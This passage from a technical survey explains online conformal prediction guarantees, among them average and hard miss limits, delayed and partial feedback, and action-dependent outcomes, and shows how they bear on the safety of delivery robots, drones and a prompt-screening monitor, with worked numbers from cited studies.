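An alarm does not correct the prediction regions. Fang combines adaptive conformal inference with a confidence sequence to limit the average miss probability, even if the data change in unknown ways. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the miss probabilities ν_t since the first step is at most the target α at every moment. Fang's impossibility theorem rules out such a guarantee for every single step, but not for an average.

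Two things stand between adaptive conformal inference and this guarantee. The number of misses can exceed αt before the method has adapted, and the sum of the probabilities can exceed the number of misses by the margin of the confidence sequence. Fang therefore adds the margin to the number of misses and calls the result the certified sum, S_t^c. The new working level is

α_{t+1} = α + γ(αt − S_t^c − B)

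Here B is a buffer. With the plain number of misses in place of S_t^c and without the buffer, this is ordinary adaptive conformal inference. The buffer must satisfy

B ≥ α/γ − α + c

where c is the most by which the certified sum can rise in one step. For α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and c = 1, the smallest buffer is 20.9. But c would be 1 only if the margin never rose. For the three margins that Fang tests, with δ = 0.05, c lies between 4.1 and 15.5 and the buffer between 24.0 and 35.4.

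The proof uses the rule for the level. The method issues a bounded set only if the level is positive, which with this buffer means that the certified sum is below αt − c, so even a miss at step t leaves the sum below αt. If the level is zero or negative, the method issues the infinite set, which cannot miss, and the certified sum does not change. The certified sum therefore never exceeds αt, on any sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the probabilities is below the certified sum at all times, and therefore below αt, which gives the guarantee.

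With the largest of the three buffers, the robot's region is infinite for the first 154 steps, or 15 seconds. Some delay is unavoidable, because the data may change at any time and make a miss certain at the next step. To guarantee the limit on any data, a method must always have enough allowance left for that miss. At α = 0.1, the allowance does not reach one miss until step 10. After an hour, the margin is about 240 misses, so the actual miss rate has to be a little over 9%.

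### Why a fixed window stays expensive

An average since the first step can hide a recent failure, so Fang also limits rolling averages over the most recent k steps. A second algorithm issues a bounded set only if every later window containing the current step would stay within its allowance even if that set missed.

The sum of the probabilities in a window is the difference between the running sums at its end and its start. Each running sum has its own margin, which grows roughly like the square root of the total running time. A one-minute window always allows 60 misses, but after an hour the two margins add up to about 500. Counting misses can then no longer show that the window is within its limit. The only way to stay within it is to issue at most 60 bounded regions per minute and infinite ones the rest of the time, which leaves the robot standing still at least 90% of the time.

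Looking only at the misses inside the window would not help. Even if every region had a 50% chance of missing, an endless run would eventually include a minute with no misses. If the monitoring ends at a known time, such a minute has a limited number of chances to occur, and a fixed window can be useful. Otherwise the window has to grow faster than the square root of the running time. For example, if the window always covers the last half of the run, the loss shrinks towards zero.

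Fang tested both algorithms in simulations with known distributions, where the miss probabilities can be calculated exactly. Each of the 500 runs had 10,000 steps, with a target miss rate of 5%, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01. Fang added a constant bias to the errors after step 4,000. After step 7,000, Fang removed the bias, changed one regression coefficient and tripled the noise. The table shows the highest average miss probability reached in the median run.

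| Average over | Method | Highest average | Infinite sets, steps 1 to 4,000 | Infinite sets, after step 7,000 | Median width, after step 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Split conformal | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 13.2 |
| Whole run | Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 0% | 2% | 14.8 |
| Whole run | Fang | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 15.1 |
| Last half | Adaptive conformal inference | 6.7% | 0% | 2% | 14.8 |
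| Last half | Fang | 2.5% | 46% | 7% | 16.6 |
| Last 500 steps | Adaptive conformal inference | 7.5% | 0% | 2% | 14.8 |
| Last 500 steps | Fang | 0.1% | 96% | 96% | 18.7 |

Fang's methods kept the miss rate below 5% at all times in every run. Limiting the whole-run average widened the sets mainly at the start, and later sets were only about 2% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference. Limiting the average over the last 500 steps made almost all sets unbounded. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target by about as much in simulations without shifts (6.0%), so the two shifts did not cause its excess in the first comparison.

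### A limit on the misses themselves

Some users cannot tolerate even a small probability of exceeding the limit, or the 21 extra misses of adaptive conformal inference. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, gives the example of an inspector who predicts which faults a part may have and must immediately correct any fault missing from the list. The inspector's budget pays for one correction from the 10th part on, a second from the 20th, and so on. Unspent money carries over but the inspector cannot borrow, so the number of misses after t parts must never exceed t/10, rounded down.

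Liu requires at most ⌊αt⌋ misses after every step t, with certainty and on every data sequence. At α = 0.1, the limit is zero until step 10, so the first nine prediction sets must contain every possible outcome. After that, a simple guard can keep any method within the limit by issuing the full set whenever another miss would exceed it. This works even if the data drift, provided each outcome is known before the next prediction.

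The harder question is how much larger the sets have to be. To answer it, Liu assumes independent draws from one distribution and sets of limited size. Let j(q) be the smallest average size of a set that misses with probability q. Someone who knows the distribution but has no limit to obey would issue sets of average size j(α). The price of the limit is the expected total size of the sets minus T × j(α). Liu proves that it is exactly the sum of three expected costs:

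- **Unused misses.** Each miss by which the record stays below αT costs λ, the rate at which j falls as the miss probability rises past α.
- **Uneven probabilities.** The curve j bends upwards, so varying the miss probability from step to step gives larger sets on average than keeping it at α.
- **Inefficient sets.** Some sets may be larger than their miss probability requires.

The first two sources of extra size can be calculated for the robot. With exponential errors and size measured by the threshold, j(q) is 8 × ln(1/q) mm, and λ is 80 mm at α = 0.1. Each unused miss therefore adds 80 mm to the sum of the thresholds over the whole run. Alternating between miss probabilities of 5% and 15% leaves no misses unused on average, but the average threshold is about 1.2 mm higher than at a steady 10%.

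To stay within the limit, a method must either use larger sets to keep a reserve of unused misses or enlarge its sets whenever chance brings it close to the limit. Knowing the distribution does not help, because even a forecaster who misses with probability exactly 10% at every step has random runs of misses. The probability that such a forecaster stays within the limit for T steps is at most of order 1/√T.

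### Two ways to spend the allowance

Liu's counting controller is for runs of known length T. Before each step, it lists every sequence of hits and misses that stays within the limit at each remaining step and brings the total to exactly ⌊αT⌋ misses. It then sets the miss probability to the share of these sequences in which the next step is a miss. With T = 20 and α = 0.1, two misses are allowed. The first can occur no earlier than step 10, and the second only at step 20. Ten sequences qualify, one for each position of the first miss from step 10 to step 19. The miss probability is therefore 1/10 at step 10 and, if step 10 is a hit, 1/9 at step 11. At step 20, the controller outputs the empty set to force the second miss.

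This is efficient by Liu's measure but makes no sense for a robot, which would drive as if the street were empty because the limit still allowed another miss.

The barrier controller does not require the length of the run. It keeps the reserve, G = αt − (number of misses), strictly between 0 and an upper barrier L, which is 4 plus the cube root of t, rounded up. It calculates the reserve z that would follow each outcome, a miss or coverage, and gives it a weight of z(L − z), which is largest at z = L/2 and zero at 0 and L. It then multiplies the miss weight by α and the coverage weight by 1 − α, and divides each product by the sum of the two to get the probabilities of a miss and of coverage.

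At step 991, L is 14. The table shows what the controller asks of the robot, again with exponential errors.

| Reserve of misses | Miss probability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 36 mm |
| 7 | 9.9% | 18.5 mm |
| 12 | 13.5% | 16 mm |

Neither controller requires the distribution to be known. A third algorithm picks the threshold from the ranks of past scores, rounding at random between neighbouring ranks so that the miss probability is correct on average. If the curve j is smooth enough near α, estimating the threshold this way adds a loss of at most order log T.

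### Three prices for the same limit

The price depends on when the user looks at the total size of the sets.

| Criterion | Lowest possible order | Value at T = 36,000, constants omitted | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess at one final step, known in advance | log T | 10 | Counting |
| Largest expected excess at any step up to T | T^(1/3) | 33 | Barrier |
| Average, over runs, of the largest excess that occurred in each run | √T | 190 | Barrier |

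The rate T^(1/3) comes from the width of the barrier's band. With a band of width L, unused misses cause a loss of up to λL. Keeping the reserve inside the band requires changing the miss probability, which adds a loss of about 1/L² per step, or T/L² in total. The two losses balance when L is about T^(1/3). The same rate applies to a user who uses the data so far to decide when to stop.

The counting controller achieves log T because it can let the reserve run out at the end. However, any method that achieves order log T at the end has an expected excess of at least order √(T/log T) at some earlier step. The √T in the last row comes from chance, which alone moves the number of misses over T steps by about √T. In an unlucky run, the method has to make up for the extra misses with larger sets.

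Liu proves that no method can beat these orders, even one that knows both the distribution and T. Srinivas's trade-off between misses and set size, by contrast, arises because the future is unknown. The controllers keep misses within ⌊αt⌋ on any sequence, but they keep the added set size to these orders only on independent draws from one distribution. On drifting data, the added size can be far larger. The lower bounds for the first two criteria also require j to bend enough around α. If the outcome is uniformly distributed, j is a straight line, and the added size under each of the three criteria is less than the size of one full set.

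All three orders grow more slowly than T, so the excess per step tends to zero. In Liu's main simulation, with 16,380 steps, the barrier controller's total excess was 18.9, where a full set has size 1. That was only 0.13% of the total size of the ideal sets, but full sets in this example were just 14% larger than ideal ones. A robot whose full region extends one metre would use as much space on its first nine regions as on 480 ordinary ones. Although the barrier controller's excess grows at the optimal rate, it was not the smallest in this simulation. The best possible controller had an excess of about 5.7, and adaptive conformal inference with a guard and a step size tuned to the number of steps had 10.2.

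Liu also predicted house prices in California, with 5,160 test cases in random order and a 90% coverage target. Adaptive conformal inference without a guard broke the limit in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding the guard removed all violations and made the intervals 2.9% longer with one model and 4.1% longer with another. The barrier controller's intervals were 1% to 2% shorter than the guarded method's, partly because the controller issued the full set less often.

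The barrier also limits how many times a robot can miss in a row, an advantage that Liu's cost measure does not count. Under the limit of ⌊αt⌋ alone, a robot that had covered every step for an hour could miss the next 4,000. With the barrier controller, the reserve after an hour is always below 38, so the robot can then miss at most 42 times in a row. But the controller keeps the reserve below L by issuing empty regions when necessary. On a street where everyone stands still and even the smallest region covers, the reserve would climb to the upper barrier, and the robot would then get an empty region about once every ten steps.

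## Late, missing and action-dependent outcomes

Liu's guard and adaptive conformal inference both require the robot to observe each outcome before it issues the next region. Until then, the robot cannot compute err_t, which records whether the last region missed the outcome, so it cannot update its working level.

If a miss is reported late, the proof's lower limit on the level no longer holds, because reports of earlier misses can lower the level further even after the region has become infinite. If a miss is never reported, the update never subtracts it. Suppose parked vans hide half of the robot's misses and the software logs those steps as covered. The recorded miss rate still tends to 10%, but the true rate tends to 20%.

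### Forecasts several steps ahead

A robot that takes one second to stop and updates its forecast ten times a second has to predict a pedestrian's position ten steps ahead. It issues a prediction region at every step, so it has issued nine more by the time it can check whether the first one contained the pedestrian.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyse a version that applies each update ten steps later. The result from step 1 sets the level for step 11, the result from step 2 sets it for step 12, and so on. The robot then runs ten copies of adaptive conformal inference in turn, and each copy receives its last outcome before its next turn. The original proof holds for each copy, so the total bound is the sum of the ten. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, misses can exceed the target by up to 210 instead of 21. In general, forecasting h steps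 ahead makes the bound h times as large.

The alternative is to keep one threshold and update it whenever an outcome arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the number of misses then differs from αT by at most

B/η + d + 1

This is the earlier bound for largest score B and step size η, plus the longest delay d. The delay is 0 when the robot knows the outcome before the next step, but here d is 9.

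We can see why the delay is only added by considering a hypothetical threshold that counts each region's result as soon as the robot issues the region. It differs from the real threshold only by the pending updates. When the real threshold is above B, new regions cannot miss, so the hypothetical threshold falls. The hypothetical threshold can therefore rise above B only by the d pending updates and the current one, each smaller than η. The same reasoning limits how far it can fall below zero, and adding up its updates gives the bound.

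Staggered thresholds have a weaker bound, but they avoid a problem with the shared threshold. Errors are larger for predictions a second ahead, so this example multiplies all the earlier lengths by ten. The threshold is 180 mm, the step size is 100 mm, and no error exceeds ten metres. Suppose every error then jumps to 300 mm.

| Method | Misses before the regions are large enough | Highest threshold | Bound on excess misses |
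|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 | 360 mm | 101 |
| One shared threshold | 11 | 1,170 mm | 110 |
| Ten staggered thresholds | 20 | 360 mm | 1,010 |

The shared threshold recovers sooner but overshoots, because all 11 misses raise it when two would have been enough. The robot then brakes for people more than a metre from their predicted positions, and the threshold falls by only 10 mm a step.

Neither arrangement can compensate for changes during the delay. El Halabi and Brandt also bound the average squared gap between the miss probability and α, for data driven by a hidden state whose overall behaviour is stable. One term of the bound is the average distance the ideal level moves during the delay, divided by the step size γ, and another is proportional to γ. The best step size is therefore proportional to the square root of that distance.

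In one set of simulations with autocorrelated errors, interval quality depended mainly on the ratio of the outcome delay to the time over which errors stayed correlated. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of e every 20 steps, the current error has a correlation of 0.61 with the error 10 steps earlier and 0.14 with the error 40 steps earlier. The ratio of delay to correlation time was a poorer guide to overall performance when large and small errors came in clusters or when the data switched at random between regimes.

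Forecasts further ahead also need wider intervals, even if their coverage is right. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, forecast hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria with a separate working level for each of the next five hours. At a 90% target, the average interval width was 0.54 for the first hour and 1.71 for the fifth. Lowering the fifth hour's target to 70% reduced its average width to 1.01.

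### A drone that cannot measure its own error

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies staggered thresholds to an outcome that arrives late and cannot be observed directly. In the paper, a drone's controller needs an upper limit on the disturbance, which is the part of the drone's motion that its model does not predict, such as the effect of wind. Calculating the disturbance at a given moment requires the drone's acceleration, but its sensors measure only quantities such as position, velocity and tilt.

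Cherenson and Panagou therefore score the accumulated effect of the disturbance. At the end of each half-second window, they compare the drone's actual change in state with the change the model predicted, and take the largest discrepancy over any part of the window. Because the controller plans ten steps ahead, the method rotates through ten thresholds.

Turning a threshold q on this score into a limit on the disturbance itself requires a known limit L on how fast the disturbance can change, because otherwise a strong gust could be so short that it barely raises the score. If the disturbance peaks at D, it takes at least a time D/L to build up or die away, which adds at least D²/(2L) to the score. A score of at most q therefore means that D is at most √(2Lq), provided the window is long enough to contain the whole rise or fall. A second formula covers shorter windows. If the controller also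 always has a safe manoeuvre available, the drone's long-run probability of staying safe over a planning window is at least 1 − α.

In the simulated test, a drone had five seconds to fly nine metres through wind and a narrow gap between obstacles. A neural network learned the wind's effect during the flight. With a 90% target, the disturbance stayed within the conformal limit 98.8% of the time, and the drone got through. When a standard disturbance estimator replaced the conformal method, the disturbance stayed within the limit only 50% of the time and the drone hit an obstacle. When the network could not learn, the conformal limit held 94% of the time but was so large that the drone could not enter the gap.

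The test shows that the limits can be tight enough to fly with, but it provides little evidence about the guarantee. Five seconds at 20 steps a second is 100 steps, so each threshold moved only nine or ten times. The simulation also added random noise to the force, which breaks the assumption that the disturbance changes at a limited rate.

### Outcomes checked at random

Some outcomes are never known unless somebody checks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a correction that lets a robot still use the adaptive update if engineers review video of a random tenth of its steps. The working level changes only after a checked step, and the update divides the step size by the probability of a check. With γ = 0.005 and a probability of 0.1, a checked miss lowers the level by 0.045 instead of 0.0045. On average, the level moves as it would if every outcome were known.

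The correction adds noise because each checked step counts as ten. After an hour, the number of misses estimated from the checks has a standard deviation of about 170 around the true number, or half a percentage point of all steps. The correction also requires that the choice of steps to check does not depend on the outcome, so it would fail if the engineers could review only pedestrians who stayed in view.

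Wang and Simeone combine this idea with delays. Suppose a clinic makes one prediction a day, the outcome takes up to 30 days, and staff can follow only K patients at a time. Their method chooses at random whom to follow and weights the observed outcomes accordingly. The gap between the expected miss rate and α shrinks like (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), where d is again the longest delay. Ignoring constants, the gap after 3,000 patients is 0.10 for K = 1 and 0.02 for K = 5, compared with 0.01 if the staff followed everyone. Having five places is therefore nearly as good as having the 31 needed to follow all patients.

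### Outcomes revealed only when the set contains them

Suppose a system lists possible faults in an engine and a mechanic tests for each fault on the list. If the true fault is on the list, the system learns which fault it was. Otherwise, it learns only that the true fault was not on the list. This is called semi-bandit feedback.

The basic threshold update still works when scores above the threshold are hidden, because it uses only whether the set missed the outcome. Methods that calculate a threshold from past scores fail because the largest scores are missing. If a threshold covers 90% of cases and only the scores below it are revealed, the 90% quantile of those scores covers 81% of all cases. Repeating the procedure lowers coverage to about 73%.

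*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) treats threshold selection as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options called arms and learns little about the ones not chosen. Each of K candidate thresholds is an arm, and the algorithm draws one at random, favouring those with good estimated records. When the resulting set contains the true label, the algorithm receives that label and can score every candidate. When the set misses, all smaller sets would have missed too, and the algorithm gives the larger ones an optimistic estimate.

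At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.19 for a covered outcome and 0.91 for a miss, plus a small term that favours small sets. Yang and colleagues state a lemma that bounds the miss rate by the regret, but one of the lemma's terms equals the miss rate minus α by its own definition, so the lemma alone proves nothing. A direct comparison does give a bound. The full set never misses and loses 0.19 per step, apart from the size term. Each miss costs 0.72 more than that, so

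0.72 × miss rate ≤ regret per step + difference in the size terms

The regret per step shrinks like √(K ln K/T). But the size terms also shrink as the run gets longer, so low regret eventually pushes the miss rate towards zero instead of α. This protects coverage but makes the sets larger. The bound is also loose. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 steps, as in the paper's image test, one term alone allows a miss rate of about 60%.

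The method did much better than that in practice. On the images, its miss rate approached the 15% target, even when the scoring model changed over time. On the wing-noise data, its miss rate was below the target. MVP, which saw every outcome, issued smaller sets in both cases.

### Predicting or asking, but never both

A monitor that screens prompts to a language model may get even less feedback. It either classifies a prompt itself, and nobody checks the answer, or passes it to a human reviewer, who supplies the true label. In this setting, which Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, the system never learns whether any of its own prediction sets contained the true label.

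The algorithm queries the label on a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of the steps and uses those labels to estimate how every candidate threshold would have done. On the other steps, it draws a threshold with a probability that grows with its estimated total reward. Each threshold m is between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the full set. Its reward is 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. The user chooses β, which acts as the coverage target. Querying the label also gives a reward of 0 and counts as a miss.

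Coverage follows from two facts about this reward. The full set earns β at every step, so the best fixed threshold earns at least that much on average. The algorithm can earn at most 1 per step, and only when it covers, so its coverage is at least its average reward. Coverage is therefore at least β minus the regret per step. With M candidate thresholds, this gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3)

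For 36,000 prompts, 32 thresholds and β = 0.9, the monitor would make about 1,090 queries, and the bound guarantees 76% coverage. Bringing the guarantee within one percentage point of β takes about 100 million prompts. Skalse and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the regret in this game grow more slowly than T^(2/3), so a better method of learning the thresholds cannot improve the rate.

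No general limit on set size is possible, because the true label might always be the one the model ranks last. In a test on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade a safety filter, the model chose among 14 labels and was right 59% of the time. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets held three labels on average and included the true one 72% of the time. With only eight thresholds, they held nearly six and included it 78% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given every true label, produced smaller sets at comparable coverage, but the gap was modest given that the new method received only about 5% of those labels.

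The guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of prompts and labels is fixed in advance, so it does not apply when a user reacts to the monitor's decisions.

### When braking changes the outcome

Pedestrians react to the robot. If it brakes, they usually keep walking, but if it drives on, they may stop, jump back or run. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, one for each action. Here, one is where the pedestrian would go if the robot braked, and the other is where the pedestrian would go if it drove on. Only the outcome of the chosen action occurs.

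The robot's calibration record can therefore look clean while an untested action is unsafe. Suppose that when someone is close, the regions cover 91% of outcomes if the robot brakes and 50% if it drives on. If the robot brakes 98% of the time, overall coverage is

0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 50% = 90.2%

This record might encourage the engineers to let the robot brake only half the time, and coverage would then fall to 70.5%. If the robot had always braked, the record would contain no evidence about what happens when it drives on, such as whether people step aside or into its path.

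Adaptive conformal inference keeps its guarantee here, since its proof allows outcomes to depend on earlier actions. After the change of policy, it would enlarge the regions until the long-run miss rate returned to 10%. But the misses that prompt it to enlarge them would occur while the robot is driving towards people.

Giving each action its own prediction set does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the robot can brake or swerve, and each action's set covers 90% of that action's outcomes. The robot takes the action whose set has the better worst outcome. If a set wrongly leaves out a collision, its action looks safer than it is. If the two sets are never wrong in the same situation, one of them is wrong in 20% of situations. The robot can choose the action with the wrong set in all of these, which leaves only 80% coverage for the chosen action.

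Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore require coverage for the action that the sets themselves recommend:

P(Y(a*) is in C(X, a*)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is the observed situation, C(X, a) is the set for action a, Y(a) is that action's outcome, and a* is the action with the best worst case. Zheng and Jin call this property policy-coupled coverage. It implies that with probability at least 1 − α, the result is no worse than the worst case the robot planned for. They also prove that if this coverage is all that is known about the data, no other rule for choosing actions has a better guarantee, by a measure based on the utility a decision-maker can count on with probability 1 − α.

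The definition is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which outcome the sets must cover. Zheng and Jin avoid this by splitting the past data into three parts. They fit a model of each action's outcomes on the first part and use the second to set a rule for which action to take in each situation. They then keep that rule fixed and calibrate the sets on the third part without changing the recommended actions. The calibration uses only cases where the logged action matches the rule's choice, and weights each by 1 divided by the probability with which that action was taken.

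In a simulation with three actions, this method kept its coverage close to the target, while a method that ignored the effect of actions fell slightly short. Zheng and Jin also used data from a marketing trial with 64,000 customers, a random third of whom received no email. Both methods reached their coverage targets on these data, but the one that ignored the effect of actions covered more than necessary, and the guaranteed benefit of its decisions was lower.

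The method needs independent logged cases, which a stream of pedestrians does not provide, and every action it recommends must have been tried. In the email trial, each action had a probability of at least a third, so no weight exceeded 3. If the robot drove on in only 2% of 1,000 logged situations, and the new rule recommends driving on in all of them, only 20 cases can be used, each with a weight of 50. At α = 0.1, the threshold would have to be the second largest of those 20 errors. Collecting more of these cases would require the robot to drive on at random near people. The engineers could use actors on a test track instead, but then they would have to assume that people in the street react as the actors do.

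## From coverage to safe actions

After an hour of driving, the robot's engineers have a log in which 90% of the regions contained the pedestrian's movement. To conclude that the robot drives safely, they need five premises:

1. The prediction set contains the outcome at the stated rate.
2. The robot's action is safe for every outcome in the set.
3. Such an action exists.
4. The set stays valid once the robot takes the action.
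5. The quantity that the set covers is the one that causes harm.

If all five hold, harm can occur only on a miss, so it occurs on at most a share α of steps. The true share may be much lower because many misses are harmless.

### One miss a second

At ten predictions a second, α = 0.1 means one miss a second on average, but adaptive conformal inference can miss for many seconds in a row after a calm period.

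Papers on robot control sometimes claim stronger safety guarantees than they prove. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) plans a path that avoids prediction regions around other moving agents. Its stated goal is to satisfy a safety constraint with a chosen probability at every time step, but its theorem bounds only the average coverage over the run. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims safety with high probability based on the same kind of average.

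In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) object to controllers that limit only the average violation over time, because a robot near people needs a guarantee at each step. Their method weights past data unequally, as Barber and colleagues do, so its guarantee depends on how closely those data match the present.

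The robot also has to plan more than one step ahead. It takes a second to stop, so an action that is safe for the next tenth of a second can still make a collision unavoidable. Suppose it plans two seconds ahead, with one region for each of the 20 steps. If each region misses with probability 10% and the misses are independent, the probability that all 20 regions cover is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

If the misses may depend on one another, the engineers can use the union bound: the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the 20 separate probabilities. To cover the whole plan with 90% probability, they then need α = 0.1/20 = 0.005 per step. This raises the threshold for the first step from 18 mm to 42 mm, as calculated earlier for 99.5% coverage. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 199 calibration errors to give a finite threshold at this α. With five people in view, each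 plan has 100 regions, and α falls to 0.001.

Even at 90% joint coverage, one plan in ten may contain a miss, and the robot makes ten plans a second. To average one such plan an hour with a single pedestrian in view, α has to be 1 in 720,000. The engineers would have to collect errors for 20 hours before the threshold became finite. With adaptive conformal inference and γ = 0.005, a single miss would also make the region infinite for about 20 hours, because it now takes 719,999 covered outcomes to offset one miss.

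The engineers can avoid the union bound by treating a whole plan as one outcome. They could divide the error at each of the 20 steps by the typical error that far ahead, then use the largest result as the plan's score. Dixit and colleagues instead keep a separate working level for each number of steps ahead. Their theorem covers only the regions one step ahead. For later steps, they assume that recent errors are a good guide to the next ones, while acknowledging that these errors are not independent draws from one distribution.

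### What failure-free driving can show

Suppose the engineers want to show by testing that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, this probability falls to 5% after about three million trials. The engineers therefore need about three million failure-free trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

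At a tenth of a second per step, the robot completes three million steps in 83 hours. But a failure rate of one in a million per step allows a failure every 28 hours, and steps so close together are not independent. If each encounter with a pedestrian lasts five seconds and counts as one trial, three million encounters take about 4,200 hours.

Aviation has a much stricter target. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis*, catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, and no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead analyse which combinations of component failures would be catastrophic and how likely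 they are.

A delivery robot endangers fewer people than an airliner, so a regulator might accept a higher rate of catastrophes. But with 3,600 misses an hour, the robot would meet the aviation target only if fewer than one miss in 3.6 trillion led to a catastrophe. Nearly all of that reduction would have to come from safeguards other than the prediction sets, such as a low speed, a soft bumper or an independent emergency brake.

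### When no safe action is left

When the region is infinite, the robot can only stop. Stopping is usually safe on a pavement but may not be halfway across a cycle lane, and a fast-moving drone cannot stop within one step.

In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested a planner like the one Dixit and colleagues proposed. They used recorded pedestrians in a crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, whereas Dixit and colleagues' case study was a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. A simulated robot had to cross the scene while avoiding prediction regions with a 99% coverage target. It took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at each of the three step sizes tested.

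Lekeufack and colleagues give two reasons for these collisions. Sometimes the regions grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. Other times they grew so large that no path remained, and a pedestrian ran into the stationary robot. One wrong prediction about someone far away could block every path.

These pedestrians were recordings, so they could not step around the robot as real people can. But real people's reactions can also invalidate the sets, for example when the robot starts to drive on where it used to brake.

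### Covering the wrong quantity

The robot's prediction regions cover how far a pedestrian moves, but harm comes from contact. If a region describes the centre of a person's body, it can cover where that centre ends up even when the robot hits the pram in front of them. Someone hidden behind a parked van has no region, so if the robot hits them, the log won't show a coverage failure.

*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2023) gives a measured example of this problem. A neural network estimated the distance to every point in a road scene from a colour image, with an interval for each pixel. Average coverage over all pixels was 80.00%, which was on target, but coverage at the centre of the image fell below 60% in more than 19% of the frames. The overall figure is therefore little reassurance for a car that depends most on the centre. The intervals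 were also wide, with an average length of 18 metres.

### Limiting losses instead of misses

If some misses do more harm than others, the engineers can replace the miss count with a loss that reflects the difference. Feldman and colleagues do this with a method called rolling risk control. It adjusts a parameter θ that enlarges the set as it rises:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(ℓ_t − r)

Here ℓ_t is the loss at step t and r is the average loss the user accepts. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is the familiar threshold update. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, below r for the full set and above r for the empty set, and that the method issues one of these two sets whenever θ passes a fixed limit in either direction. The average loss over T steps then differs from r by at most a constant divided by T, on any sequence.

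Suppose the engineers assign a loss of 1 to missing someone within two metres and 0.1 to missing anyone further away. With r = 0.01, the total loss over an hour is about 360, apart from the constant, so the robot can miss nearby people about 360 times, compared with 3,600 under ordinary 90% coverage. Feldman and colleagues also extend the method to several losses at once, so a car could limit both the average miss rate over all pixels and how often coverage is poor at the centre.

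Conformal decision theory does without the prediction set. Lekeufack and colleagues adjust a number λ that determines how boldly the robot acts:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t)

The loss ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, now measures the result of the robot's action, and ε is its target average. The guarantee requires a safe setting, λ_safe. If λ stays at or below this value for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be at most ε, whatever the data. The average loss after t steps is then at most

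ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

for every t from K onwards. The proof adds up the updates, as for adaptive conformal inference, and shows that λ cannot fall below λ_safe − Kη.

For the robot, λ could be a speed limit, with a loss of 1 whenever the moving robot comes within 50 cm of somebody and ε set to 0.001. The limit starts at 1 m/s and η is 0.1 m/s, so each close pass lowers the limit by about 0.1 m/s, and the limit takes 100 seconds without another close pass to recover. The limit never falls faster than the robot can brake, so a limit of zero is safe immediately and K is 1. The number of close passes then exceeds the target by at most 11, so there can be at most 47 in the first hour. The engineers can also cap the speed limit at 1 m/s without losing this guarantee, because the guarantee is only an upper bound on the loss.

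The guarantee would fail if the loss also counted people who walk into a stationary robot, because no speed limit could then keep the loss low. The engineers need a different argument to show that standing still is safe.

In the test with recorded pedestrians, λ determined how strongly the planner avoided people. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to cross | Closest approach | Collision |
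|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| Prediction regions, fixed level | 27.2 s | 0.08 m | yes |
| Prediction regions, adaptive level | 24.7–26.7 s | 0.79–0.80 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | no |
| Always very cautious | never | 2.27 m | no |

With a large enough step size, the conformal controller was faster than the planners that used prediction regions and avoided collisions. One advantage was that it ignored prediction errors that did not affect the robot's path. But the results come from one scene with one start and one goal. The guarantee also did not rule out collisions, because it covered only the average distance from people. A robot that touches people half the time and stays four metres away the rest of the time also keeps an average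 distance of two metres.

The guarantee is more useful when the user cares about the average loss itself. Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a factory robot that picks items from a conveyor belt. The controller adjusted the belt's speed to limit failed grasps to 5%, and did as well as a method that knew the failure probabilities in advance.

### Larger corrections for worse failures

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, keep the prediction set but enlarge it more after a serious failure. Their planner predicts a safety margin for each action, such as the distance to the nearest person minus 50 cm. It accepts an action only if the predicted margin is at least as large as the current threshold for prediction errors. After each step, the working level changes by

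α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − L_t), where L_t = err_t × (1 + βc_t)

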